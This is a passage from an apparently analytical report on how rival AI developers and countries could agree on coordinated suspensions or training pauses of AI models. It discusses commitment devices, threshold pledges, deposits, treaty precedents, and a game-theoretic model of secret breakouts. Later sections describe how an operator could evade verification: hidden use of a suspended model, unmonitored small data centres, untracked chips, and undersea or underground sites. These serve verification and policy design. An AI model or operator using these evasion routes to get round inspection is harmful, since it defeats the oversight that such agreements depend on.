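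Large companies could still write the agreement to suit themselves. If restarting a suspended model required $50 million of tests, Alder and Birch might pay without much trouble while Cedar went out of business. Alder and Birch also appoint their own tester, which is what worries Karpf. A tester appointed and paid by the government would be better.

### What Chinese commentators doubt

Five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the commentary that reports Sacks' June argument. They mostly doubt Anthropic and the terms of its proposal. They quote Western critics who think Anthropic exaggerates how soon AI will improve itself, but they don't argue that slowing AI down would be wrong in principle.

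Their objections to the terms overlap with Goldstein's. Companies can train models in private data centres, and thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would fall outside any pact. Models also change so fast that an agreement might cover systems that were out of date by the time it was finished. The researchers add that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on its classified networks. They were writing about development, but the Pentagon agreements are at least as serious a problem for a suspension, because Beijing could not see whether the copies on those networks had stopped running.

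The researchers trust Anthropic, the proposer, even less. The company confidentially filed to go public, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, three days before it published its essay, and it released Fable 5 five days after the essay. It had also reportedly sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. The researchers point out that Anthropic's two limits on military use, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect people in the United States.

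A reciprocal suspension requires less trust in Anthropic's motives than the company's essay did. Beijing wouldn't need to believe Anthropic was sincere if it could check that Claude was off and restart its own models if Claude was still running. But any Chinese negotiator who had read the commentary would want the agreement to cover the National Security Agency's copy of Claude too, and Washington would find that very hard to accept.

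The Tencent article about a company that delays a product also doubts the terms, but it warns about stopping alone, which reciprocity is meant to avoid.

Neither publication is an official statement of the Chinese government's position. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies. A government with that worry has reason to resist a long pause that would leave American companies permanently ahead. But a one-week suspension would not put China further behind, and the United States would give up more that week because its models are better.

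## How promises that wait for each other can take effect

Supporters of stopping first say that companies will wait forever if each waits for its rivals to stop. Some public statements do have this problem. Demis Hassabis would support a pause in AI development if everyone else paused too, and Anthropic expects it would slow its own development if its rivals verifiably did. Both statements could stay true indefinitely without anyone pausing.

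### Two promises, two outcomes

Suppose Alder promises "we will stop if Birch stops" and Birch promises "we will stop if Alder stops". If only one firm stops, the other has broken its promise. If both stop, both have kept their promises. They have also kept them if neither stops, because neither condition has been met. The promises therefore don't determine whether both firms stop or neither does. Since both firms' models are already running when they make the promises, the most likely result is that both keep running.

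*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes this problem and a worse one, in which two retailers each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

Two developers can avoid waiting for each other to stop if their promises depend on something other than the rival's stopping. Under coordinated pausing, one developer must stop first after a failed test. In the sample agreement between Alder and Birch, both must stop at noon if the tester's report requires it. The rival's conduct matters only at 1 p.m., when either may restart if the other is still running. This works once both firms have signed, but if each refuses to sign before the other does, they are again waiting for each other.

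### Signing at the same moment

Alder and Birch can get round this by having a third party hold their signatures. A treaty's depositary keeps the signed documents and tells the parties when enough have arrived. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. A law firm could do the same job for Alder and Birch. Each would send it a signed copy of the same text by Friday evening. If both copies arrived and the wording matched, the law firm would announce that the agreement was in force. If only Alder's arrived, the law firm would return it without telling Birch, and Alder would not be bound.

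Two parties can also exchange documents in person. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did this in Moscow on June 1, 1988, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took effect that day.

A firm gives up almost nothing by signing first on these terms, so signing first takes much less courage than being the first to switch off a model. For the same reason, Birch can infer little from Alder's signature about whether Alder will stop when the time comes. The depositary can confirm that both firms have signed, but it can't turn off their servers.

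### Promises that read each other

Kalai and colleagues worked out how much two parties could achieve if their conditional promises always took effect. In their model, each party chooses a "commitment device", such as a contract, a computer program or an agent with fixed instructions, and the device then makes the party's move. A device may respond to the other party's device, but not to the move that device makes. This keeps the promises from waiting for each other, because both parties choose their devices before either device acts.

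One example is a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one never leaves a spouse worse off than any other choice, and both spouses are better off if they both do it. Alder could imitate the flexible lawyer with a document that says "stop our model at noon if Birch has lodged this same document, and otherwise keep it running".

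The theorem applies to any game between two players who each have a finite number of possible moves. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. The paper proves that a suitable set of devices lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any average payoffs that are possible in the original game and give each player at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. Commitment is voluntary, so a player can ignore the devices and simply make a move. The result extends to more than two players if those punishing a defector can coordinate.

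The theorem covers average payoffs because some fair outcomes require drawing lots. Suppose hospitals need one of the two services to stay up, and neither firm wants to be the one that suspends its model. Each firm could put a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope. Alder's model would stay on if the numbers match, and Birch's would if they differ. A firm that chooses its number at random has an even chance of keeping its model on, whatever the other firm writes.

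These results depend on the demanding assumptions that the players know each other's payoffs and that each device can read the other and always works as designed. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, but they can then reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know. This restriction matters if Alder knows its fault is worse than Birch thinks. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that players can sometimes do better if they can also reveal information conditionally. For example, Alder could offer to show its test results if Birch shows its own.

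Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. An ordinary contract is a weaker device, since Alder's managers could decide, as the deadline neared, to pay damages instead of complying. The theorem also allows many equilibria, including one in which both firms ignore the devices and keep running their systems. The firms would still have to talk and agree on one text, which Kalai and colleagues consider fairly likely when the parties can communicate.

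### Five firms and a threshold

With more than two firms, a threshold pledge is simpler, because no firm has to suspend its model until a set number have signed. Suppose five firms have models with the same fault. A firm that suspends its model loses $10 million in sales. Each suspension is worth $3 million to each of the five firms, including the one that suspends, because fewer attacks mean fewer lawsuits and less public anger at the industry.

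| Firms suspended | Net result for each suspended firm ($ million) | Net result for each firm still running ($ million) | Total for all five ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | +3 | +5 |
| 2 | −4 | +6 | +10 |
| 3 | −1 | +9 | +15 |
| 4 | +2 | +12 | +20 |
| 5 | +5 | – | +25 |

A firm that suspends loses 10 and gets back only 3 from its own suspension, whatever the others do. Suspending can therefore be profitable for a firm only if its decision changes what the others do. Yet each suspension adds 5 to the total.

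A threshold of three wouldn't help, because three signers would lose 1 each and any of them would do better to withdraw. With a threshold of four, four signers would net 2 each, and none would want to withdraw because the pledge would then fail and they would get nothing. But the fifth firm gets 12 by staying out and would get only 5 by joining, so every firm would prefer to be the one that stays out. If two firms try to do this, the pledge fails. Suppose the firms can't talk and each signs with the same probability. Signing and refusing give the same average payoff when that probability is 8 in 15, and the pledge then gets four or more signatures only about 23% of the time. Firms that can negotiate should do much better.

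With a threshold of five, no firm can free-ride. A firm that signs gets 5 if the others sign too and loses nothing if they don't, while a firm that refuses gets nothing. Five identical firms should therefore all sign, but any one of them can block the agreement by refusing. If one firm thinks the danger is exaggerated and values each suspension at 1 instead of 3, a full suspension would leave it 5 worse off. It would refuse, and the other four would each miss out on 5. A firm that took the danger seriously might also refuse until the others paid it.

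A threshold of four is therefore better if one firm is unlikely to sign, although the signers gain less. The numbers overstate the benefit of this threshold because they leave out the customers the outsider would take from the suspended firms. If each signer lost more than 2 this way, four firms would no longer be enough.

### Paying firms to sign

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A resident may stay at home because he expects his neighbours to build it without him, or because he expects too few of them to come and doesn't want to waste his effort. A threshold pledge, which economists call an assurance contract, removes the fear of wasted effort because work starts only if enough people agree to help. If the mayor sets the threshold at every resident, nobody can free-ride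 either. The town may still flood, because if walking to the town hall is a small nuisance and each resident expects the others not to bother, they all stay at home.

Tabarrok's solution is a dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor pays those who signed if too few sign. Suppose a sponsor promises 1 to each firm that signs if any of the five refuses. A firm that signs gets 5 if the other four sign and 1 if any of them refuses, while a firm that refuses gets nothing. Signing is now a dominant choice, meaning it is better for a firm whatever its rivals do. If all five firms see this, they sign and the sponsor pays nothing. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

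The payment doesn't prevent free-riding when the threshold is four, because a firm that expects the other four to sign still prefers 12 to 5. Tabarrok shows that if the threshold is lower than the whole group, exactly that many people sign in equilibrium. The payment must also be small, because if it were more than 6.25, four signers would collect more than 25 between them when the pledge failed, and they could pay the fifth firm to refuse.

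A harder problem is that the sponsor may not know how much each party values the result. Tabarrok considers a large group whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, where each person knows only his own. To maximize profit, the sponsor would then choose terms under which the contract succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives a similar reason to doubt that these contracts can raise much money under realistic conditions.

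A government that sponsored a suspension wouldn't be looking for profit, but it would have to guess how seriously each firm took the fault. If it misjudged one of the five, it would owe the other four money for a suspension that never happened. The contract also rewards firms only for signing, so the others would need something else, such as a forfeitable deposit, to deal with a firm that signed and kept its model running.

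### Who matches whom in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that many people will cooperate if others do, at least for small sums. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor lost 0.6. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, and the experimenters randomly chose one member of each group whose table would count. The students played only once, so nobody could profit from building a reputation.

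Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen students gave nothing regardless of what the others gave, and six increased their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens, then reduced them. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. The experimenters therefore expected contributions to keep falling in a repeated game, as each person gave slightly less than the others had. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) later confirmed in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* that this imperfect matching drives the decline.

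If one company stopped first, those that followed might therefore do a little less than it had. For example, they might suspend their models for fewer days or let their own engineers keep using them. A threshold pledge with one fixed text leaves less room for this.

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested a rule for carrying out promises that wait for each other. He had 195 people in Heidelberg play in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone had 10 points to keep or invest, and each investment paid 6 points to every member who benefited from the project. In some groups, people chose whether to invest. In the others, each person stated how many others had to invest for them to invest too. A computer found the largest set of people whose conditions could all be met and made them invest. If all five said "only if four others do", all five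 invested, even though their conditions would also have allowed nobody to invest.

In groups where everyone benefited equally and knew it, people invested 93% of the time under the conditional rule over the last ten rounds, compared with 60% without it. In other groups, each member had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody knew which members would get nothing. Among those who did benefit, the rates were 81% and 53%, although cooperation under the conditional rule collapsed at the end. The published version, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, also reports significantly higher contributions under the conditional rule. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, people could offer varying amounts. When they knew one another's payoffs, almost 80% of outcomes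 were efficient, meaning that nobody could have done better without someone else doing worse.

A depositary could use the same rule for AI companies. Each firm would privately tell it how many rivals had to suspend with them, and the depositary would announce the largest group whose conditions were met. The firms wouldn't have to negotiate a single threshold. In the five-firm example, four firms that each required three others would suspend together even if the fifth refused.

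However, the experiment was easier than the real problem in several ways. The computer carried out everyone's promises, so nobody could cheat. Two investors were enough for both to come out ahead, whereas the five-firm example needs four. The conditional rule also did only about as well as free choice in the early rounds and gained its large advantage after practice, but companies facing a dangerous fault may get only one attempt.

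### Forty-four states or eleven

Governments have set both very high and fairly low thresholds for treaties to take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a list have ratified it. The list covers states that had nuclear research or power reactors during the treaty's negotiation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. By September 24, 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 have no ratification in effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

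One country's refusal can also give another an excuse. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled gases in 1986. UNEP's *Article 16* gives this rule and sets January 1, 1989, as the earliest starting date. The protocol took effect that day, less than 16 months after countries began signing it. Only a party responsible for more than a third of consumption could have blocked it alone. A pledge among AI companies could likewise count each firm's share of total use, so that several small firms couldn't bring it into force while the largest stayed out.

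The entry rules explain only part of the difference between the two treaties. Chemical companies could make substitutes for the gases, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so countries gained less by free-riding. A lower threshold would have brought the test ban into force years ago, but the ban still wouldn't have bound the United States or China, which have never ratified it. A threshold pledge achieves little if it can take effect without the parties that pose the danger.

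The stalled nuclear test ban treaty has still done some good. Its organisation runs a worldwide system for detecting tests, and North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. Other countries have refrained from testing without waiting for all 44 required ratifications, which gives some support to the case for stopping before others commit. But the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief warned that a new test could trigger others.

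The test ban's timetable would be far too slow for AI. The treaty has a 180-day wait before it takes effect and, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026) notes, requires six months' notice of withdrawal. A company whose model has a dangerous fault may have only hours to act. The parties would therefore have to bring a pledge into force in advance, so that in an emergency it only needed to be triggered. They might also agree more easily at that stage, when no company yet knows whose model will fail.

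### A walkout by researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, applies a threshold pledge to employees. If at least N employees at each frontier AI company signed, every signatory would walk away from their "work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. The author left N and K open and suggested seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could, for example, take unpaid leave or come to work and do only safety research. Models already in service would keep running, because the pledge covers only work that makes AI more capable.

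Researchers would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but a website would keep the names secret unless the threshold was met. Until then, it would publish the number of signatures at each company without identifying the companies. A hesitant researcher could see that others were willing, which might overcome the fear that keeps Tabarrok's residents at home. But supporters wouldn't know which company was short of signatures.

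The author admits that there is probably no way to verify a work email address without some risk of the employer finding out. Signatories could lose their jobs, and some couldn't afford months without pay. A researcher dismissed while on an American work visa might have only 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China could also face government scrutiny. One commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, and estimated that less trustworthy companies were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need the help of xAI's staff.

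The trigger has the same weakness as the test ban's list of 44 states. If N were 50 and only 49 people at DeepSeek signed, nobody at the other six companies would have to stop. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the threshold easier to reach, but the author wonders whether Western researchers would still take part.

The author thinks the pledge could help even if it failed, because many signatures would show that researchers were willing to make sacrifices to slow AI down, and too few would be evidence that the industry can't regulate itself. But too few could equally mean that researchers weren't very worried or didn't trust the website.

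The author planned to start by surveying researchers about what terms they would accept, but could not lead the project and invited others to take it over. It is unclear whether anyone has. More than a thousand AI company employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development, but signing it did not commit them to stop working.

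## When secretly restarting pays

A party that has promised to suspend its AI system attempts a breakout if it secretly restarts or improves the system while the other parties keep theirs suspended. The others can limit the damage if they find out and respond within the response window, which is the time they have before they lose their position.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when a country would gain from a breakout. The two countries in the model have paused capability research, the work that makes AI more powerful. Existing AI systems can keep serving customers, so this is a training pause, not a suspension. The inputs are illustrative. Gan chose the values that the countries place on survival and power because no evidence exists to estimate them, and took the pace of AI progress from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's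 *How to pace the US frontier*. The first proposal in that paper is also to pause improving models but not running them.

### Four outcomes of a research pause

One country, the leader, starts six months ahead of the other, the follower. Each can pause or advance. The chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one advances unopposed and takes it all. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

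| What happens | Chance of survival | Value to this country if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| This country advances and the other never responds | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race openly | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| This country waits while the other advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the chance of survival times the value, minus the cost. For example, pausing together gives 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

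Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused.

### How much detection is enough

Monitoring gives the other country a chance to respond. If it discovers a breakout within the response window, it restarts its own programme, and both countries end up in the open race worth 1.0. If the chance of discovery in that window is 32%, a country that breaks out can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what it would get by keeping its promise. If the chance is any higher, the country does better on average by keeping its promise.

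A breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring this weak deters cheating only because a country would gain 0.7 if its breakout succeeded and lose 1.5 if it failed. Such monitoring offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds or values control more than Gan assumes. By Gan's formula, reducing a breakout's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

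Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times per month that it would reveal an ongoing breakout. The chance of discovery within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>, which reaches the 32% needed for deterrence when *m* × *w* is 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so *m* must be at least 0.0319. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

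The countries will pay for only so much monitoring. Each unit of *m* costs each country 27, and pausing together is worth only 1.5 more to it than racing. It will therefore pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed for deterrence is no more than this:

0.383 ÷ *w* ≤ 0.0556

The response window must therefore be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Coe and Vaynman also found a minimum and a maximum for monitoring, but their maximum came from the military secrets that inspectors might learn, while Gan's comes only from the expense. Both secrecy and expense could limit monitoring in a real agreement.

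Gan proves only that both countries could sensibly keep the agreement when the condition holds. If each expects the other to cheat, both will still race.

Nuclear negotiators also had to think about response time. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and provided for extensive on-site inspection, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify such a treaty, which separated the tasks of gathering information, judging whether cheating would matter strategically, and responding in time. A few hidden missiles would probably not have changed the balance between arsenals that large, but one hidden AI system might matter much more.

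### Whether the other country would really respond

Deterrence also depends on the victim of a breakout being willing to restart. In Gan's example the victim is willing, because racing gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. But this comparison depends on how dangerous a race would be. The example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe, while in the AI scenario behind the rest of the model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause reduces that to 2.3%.

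With those figures, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join a race that would probably destroy them both. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from secretly restarting. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes believable. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4. How the countries would get through the first six months is unclear.

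*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which deterrence fails for a different reason. The first country to build and keep control of an AI as capable as people in every area dominates so completely that a late response is worthless, whereas a country that survives a nuclear first strike can still destroy the attacker. Gan instead assumes that a victim who restarts in time returns to an even contest. That assumption is more plausible for a suspended model than for a new one, because a country that switches its old model back on at least recovers what it had.

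### Why time runs out

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after two years each country has 16 times as much. Research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so a secret programme launched then would start with its own research running four times as fast. The follower could therefore catch up much sooner, even though neither country's models have changed and the leader still appears to be six months ahead.

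At the start, the follower would need 12 months to close the six-month gap. About 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. After a year of pausing, catching up would take 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. The catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but the countries would no longer want to pay them. At month 18, each country's payoff from pausing is 1.04 after the cost of monitoring, slightly more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. By month 24 it has dropped to 0.70.

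Gan varied the example to see what would make an agreement last longer or prevent it altogether.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The victim needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
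| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. Matching safety research makes pausing safer, so the agreement is worth more to both sides and cheating is less tempting. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. A forfeitable deposit could also change the payoffs.

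Similar rivals are harder to deter. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power can catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement between these two countries begin. Competing companies may be closer to each other than Gan's two countries are, which would give them less time to respond.

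### How far to trust the dates

The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the date of month 18.9. It follows from the assumption that countries keep adding computing power while their AI models stay the same, whereas the date also depends on invented payoffs and monitoring costs. Doubling the time AI takes to progress through the dangerous period in Gan's model, from 18 months to 36, moves the date only to month 19.1. Gan treats the growth of computing power as fixed, but a long pause might discourage investment in chips, which would make the window shrink more slowly.

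More importantly, overtaking a paused rival may not give the follower a lasting advantage. In Gan's own scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day and goes unanswered for all 36 months overtakes the leader's frozen model, but the leader then restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary advantage before the leader recovers, for instance by disabling the leader's computer networks.

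Gan also assumes that the leader, if it cheated, would need 12 months to get decisively ahead, however many chips it had accumulated. If that time shrinks too, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

In the model, the countries make their choices in a single round, and a country that breaks out can't reverse that decision. Real governments could renew an agreement every few months and reward each other for past compliance, which might make cooperation easier. They would also have to deal with false alarms, which the model leaves out by assuming that every reported breakout is real and public. An inspector who mistook ordinary computing for a secret project could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

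### What changes when customers lose their service

Suspending a service adds lost sales to the cost of pausing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, shutting down every model for 30 days would have cost it about $2.7 billion in sales. It would have saved much less, because Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing and owes much of that regardless of how much it uses. Many of its customers can also leave with little or no notice.

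Gan doesn't calculate what this would do to an agreement. The figures for suspended services in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations, using Gan's formulas. Suppose the two countries suspend their AI services as well as their research, and this raises each country's cost of pausing from 0.2 to 0.5 but changes nothing else.

Pausing together is now worth 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2 to each country. An unanswered breakout still pays 3.2 and an open race still pays 1.0. Cheating has become more tempting, so the chance of detection has to be at least 45% instead of 32%. Cooperation is also worth only 1.2 more than racing, down from 1.5, which leaves less to spend on monitoring. The critical window is therefore

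27 × ln(2.2 ÷ 1.2) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 13.6 months,

where 2.2 is the difference between a successful breakout and a race, and ln is the natural logarithm. The follower can catch up in 12 months even at the start, so the agreement fails from the first day.

| Cost of pausing | Value of pausing together | Chance of detection needed | Critical window (months) | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
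| 0.2 (Gan's example) | 2.5 | 32% | 6.9 | 18.9 months |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 36% | 8.7 | Between 11 and 12 months |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 41% | 10.9 | Between 3 and 4 months |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 45% | 13.6 | Not at all |

The 0.5 cost of pausing is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. An agreement could still begin at any cost of pausing up to about 0.44. Halving the cost of monitoring would also make an agreement possible at 0.5, and it would then last until about month 19, almost exactly as long as Gan's research pause. The higher cost of pausing also makes a country's threat to restart easier to believe, because a country that waits while its rival advances now gets only 0.3.

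These figures are for a suspension of up to three years. The sample agreement between Alder and Birch lasts at most 30 days, which is too short for either firm to close a gap that takes 12 months to close. A firm would cheat on such a short suspension for other reasons, such as winning customers or using the model for something urgent.

### Public restarts and hidden use

The calculation is probably too pessimistic about public services, because it assumes that a country that cheats avoids all the losses from suspending. To win back its customers, the country would have to reopen the service publicly, and the other side could notice and restart its own within hours. In Gan's example, by contrast, a one-month delay in responding shortens the agreement by four months.

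A country that wants to cheat for longer has to keep its system hidden, so it can't serve customers. The extra 0.3 that it loses by closing its public service should therefore also be subtracted from the breakout payoff, reducing it from 3.2 to 2.9. A 37% chance of detection is then enough to deter the country, and the critical window falls to 10.3 months. The agreement can start after all and hold for between five and six months.

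This fix assumes that monitoring hidden use costs the same as monitoring secret research. If it cost just 16% more, the agreement would again fail from the first day. Hidden use could also bring an advantage much sooner. The follower in Gan's model needs months to build a better system, but an army that secretly restarts an existing one can use it the same day. If the response window were one month, enough monitoring to deter hidden use would cost each country about ten times what it gained from cooperating.

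Hidden use is also hard to find. Data centres would stay busy during a suspension because they do more than serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on Anthropic's share prospectus to show that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool and can shift it between these uses, so an inspector who saw chips running would not know whether they were running the suspended model.

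Switching the chips off would settle whether a suspended system was secretly running on them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could reliably confirm that chips in a monitored building were off, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. But a shutdown would also stop safety research and any other models on the same chips. A narrow suspension that keeps older models available to customers is harder to verify than a total one because the chips stay on.

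Some methods for verifying a training pause would not help verify a suspension of deployed systems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. They could not efficiently join a large training run, but they could still answer users' requests, which a suspension has to stop. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model. One approach they find promising is to secure the weights so that they can't leave a particular data centre, and then monitor that data centre closely.

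An operator might also run a copy in a building that nobody is watching. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A small team of engineers or military planners could use an existing model on far fewer chips. Researchers have publicly traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

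More elaborate hiding places are possible but probably unnecessary. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could hide 100,000 H100-equivalent chips under the sea to train a new model, but only under demanding conditions, and that mines or other underground sites would be much easier to maintain. A country that only wanted to keep using its old model would need far fewer chips.

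People may be easier to monitor than chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on developing and deploying AI. Three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, and a determined government could probably get round these until engineers have done much more work on them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. These need relatively little preparation, although staff are less likely to talk if their own government ordered the restart. The paper focuses on activities that use thousands of chips for months, so even all six methods together might not cover a small hidden restart.

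## Bonds, escrow and outside parties who hold the trigger

Inspectors would probably miss a small hidden restart, so the parties might also increase the penalty for getting caught. Each party can post a bond, which is money or another asset that it hands over in advance and loses if it breaks its promise.

Kings once used people as security for their promises. A king making peace might send his son to live at the other court, where the boy would suffer if his father attacked. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* describes a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling suggests that the victim make his promise credible by confessing to a crime, or committing one in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks.

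The economist Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to trade between companies. A good hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it and little to the party that holds it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the "ugly" one, because the other king is less likely to find an excuse to keep her.

### A deposit that every firm gets back

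Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, propose a two-stage deposit scheme. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit. If anyone refuses, the others get their money back and nobody has any obligation. If everyone pays, each player gets its deposit back only if it contributes its share to the common project. They show that if the deposits are the right size, there is an equilibrium in which everyone pays and then contributes, because no player can gain by backing out at either stage.

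The scheme suits the earlier example of five firms, in which a firm that suspends its model loses $10 million and gets back only $3 million from its own suspension. Once all five have paid their deposits, a firm that keeps its model running gains $7 million compared with suspending, whatever the others do, but forfeits its deposit, so a deposit of $8 million is enough to make suspending the better choice. If the other four suspend, the fifth firm gets $5 million by joining them and $4 million by cheating ($12 million minus the $8 million deposit). If all five suspend, they get their deposits back and lose only the use of the money in the meantime.

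Unlike Tabarrok's contract, this arrangement deals with a firm that signs and then keeps its model running, but a single firm can still block it by refusing to pay. The $8 million is enough only if the firms can always see who has suspended.

### How large the bond must be

Suppose Alder could gain $2 billion by secretly using its model during a suspension, and the tester would catch it with a probability of 0.4. If Alder forfeits a bond of *B* billion dollars when caught, cheating earns it 2 − 0.4*B* billion dollars more than honesty on average. The bond must therefore be at least $5 billion to make cheating no more profitable than honesty.

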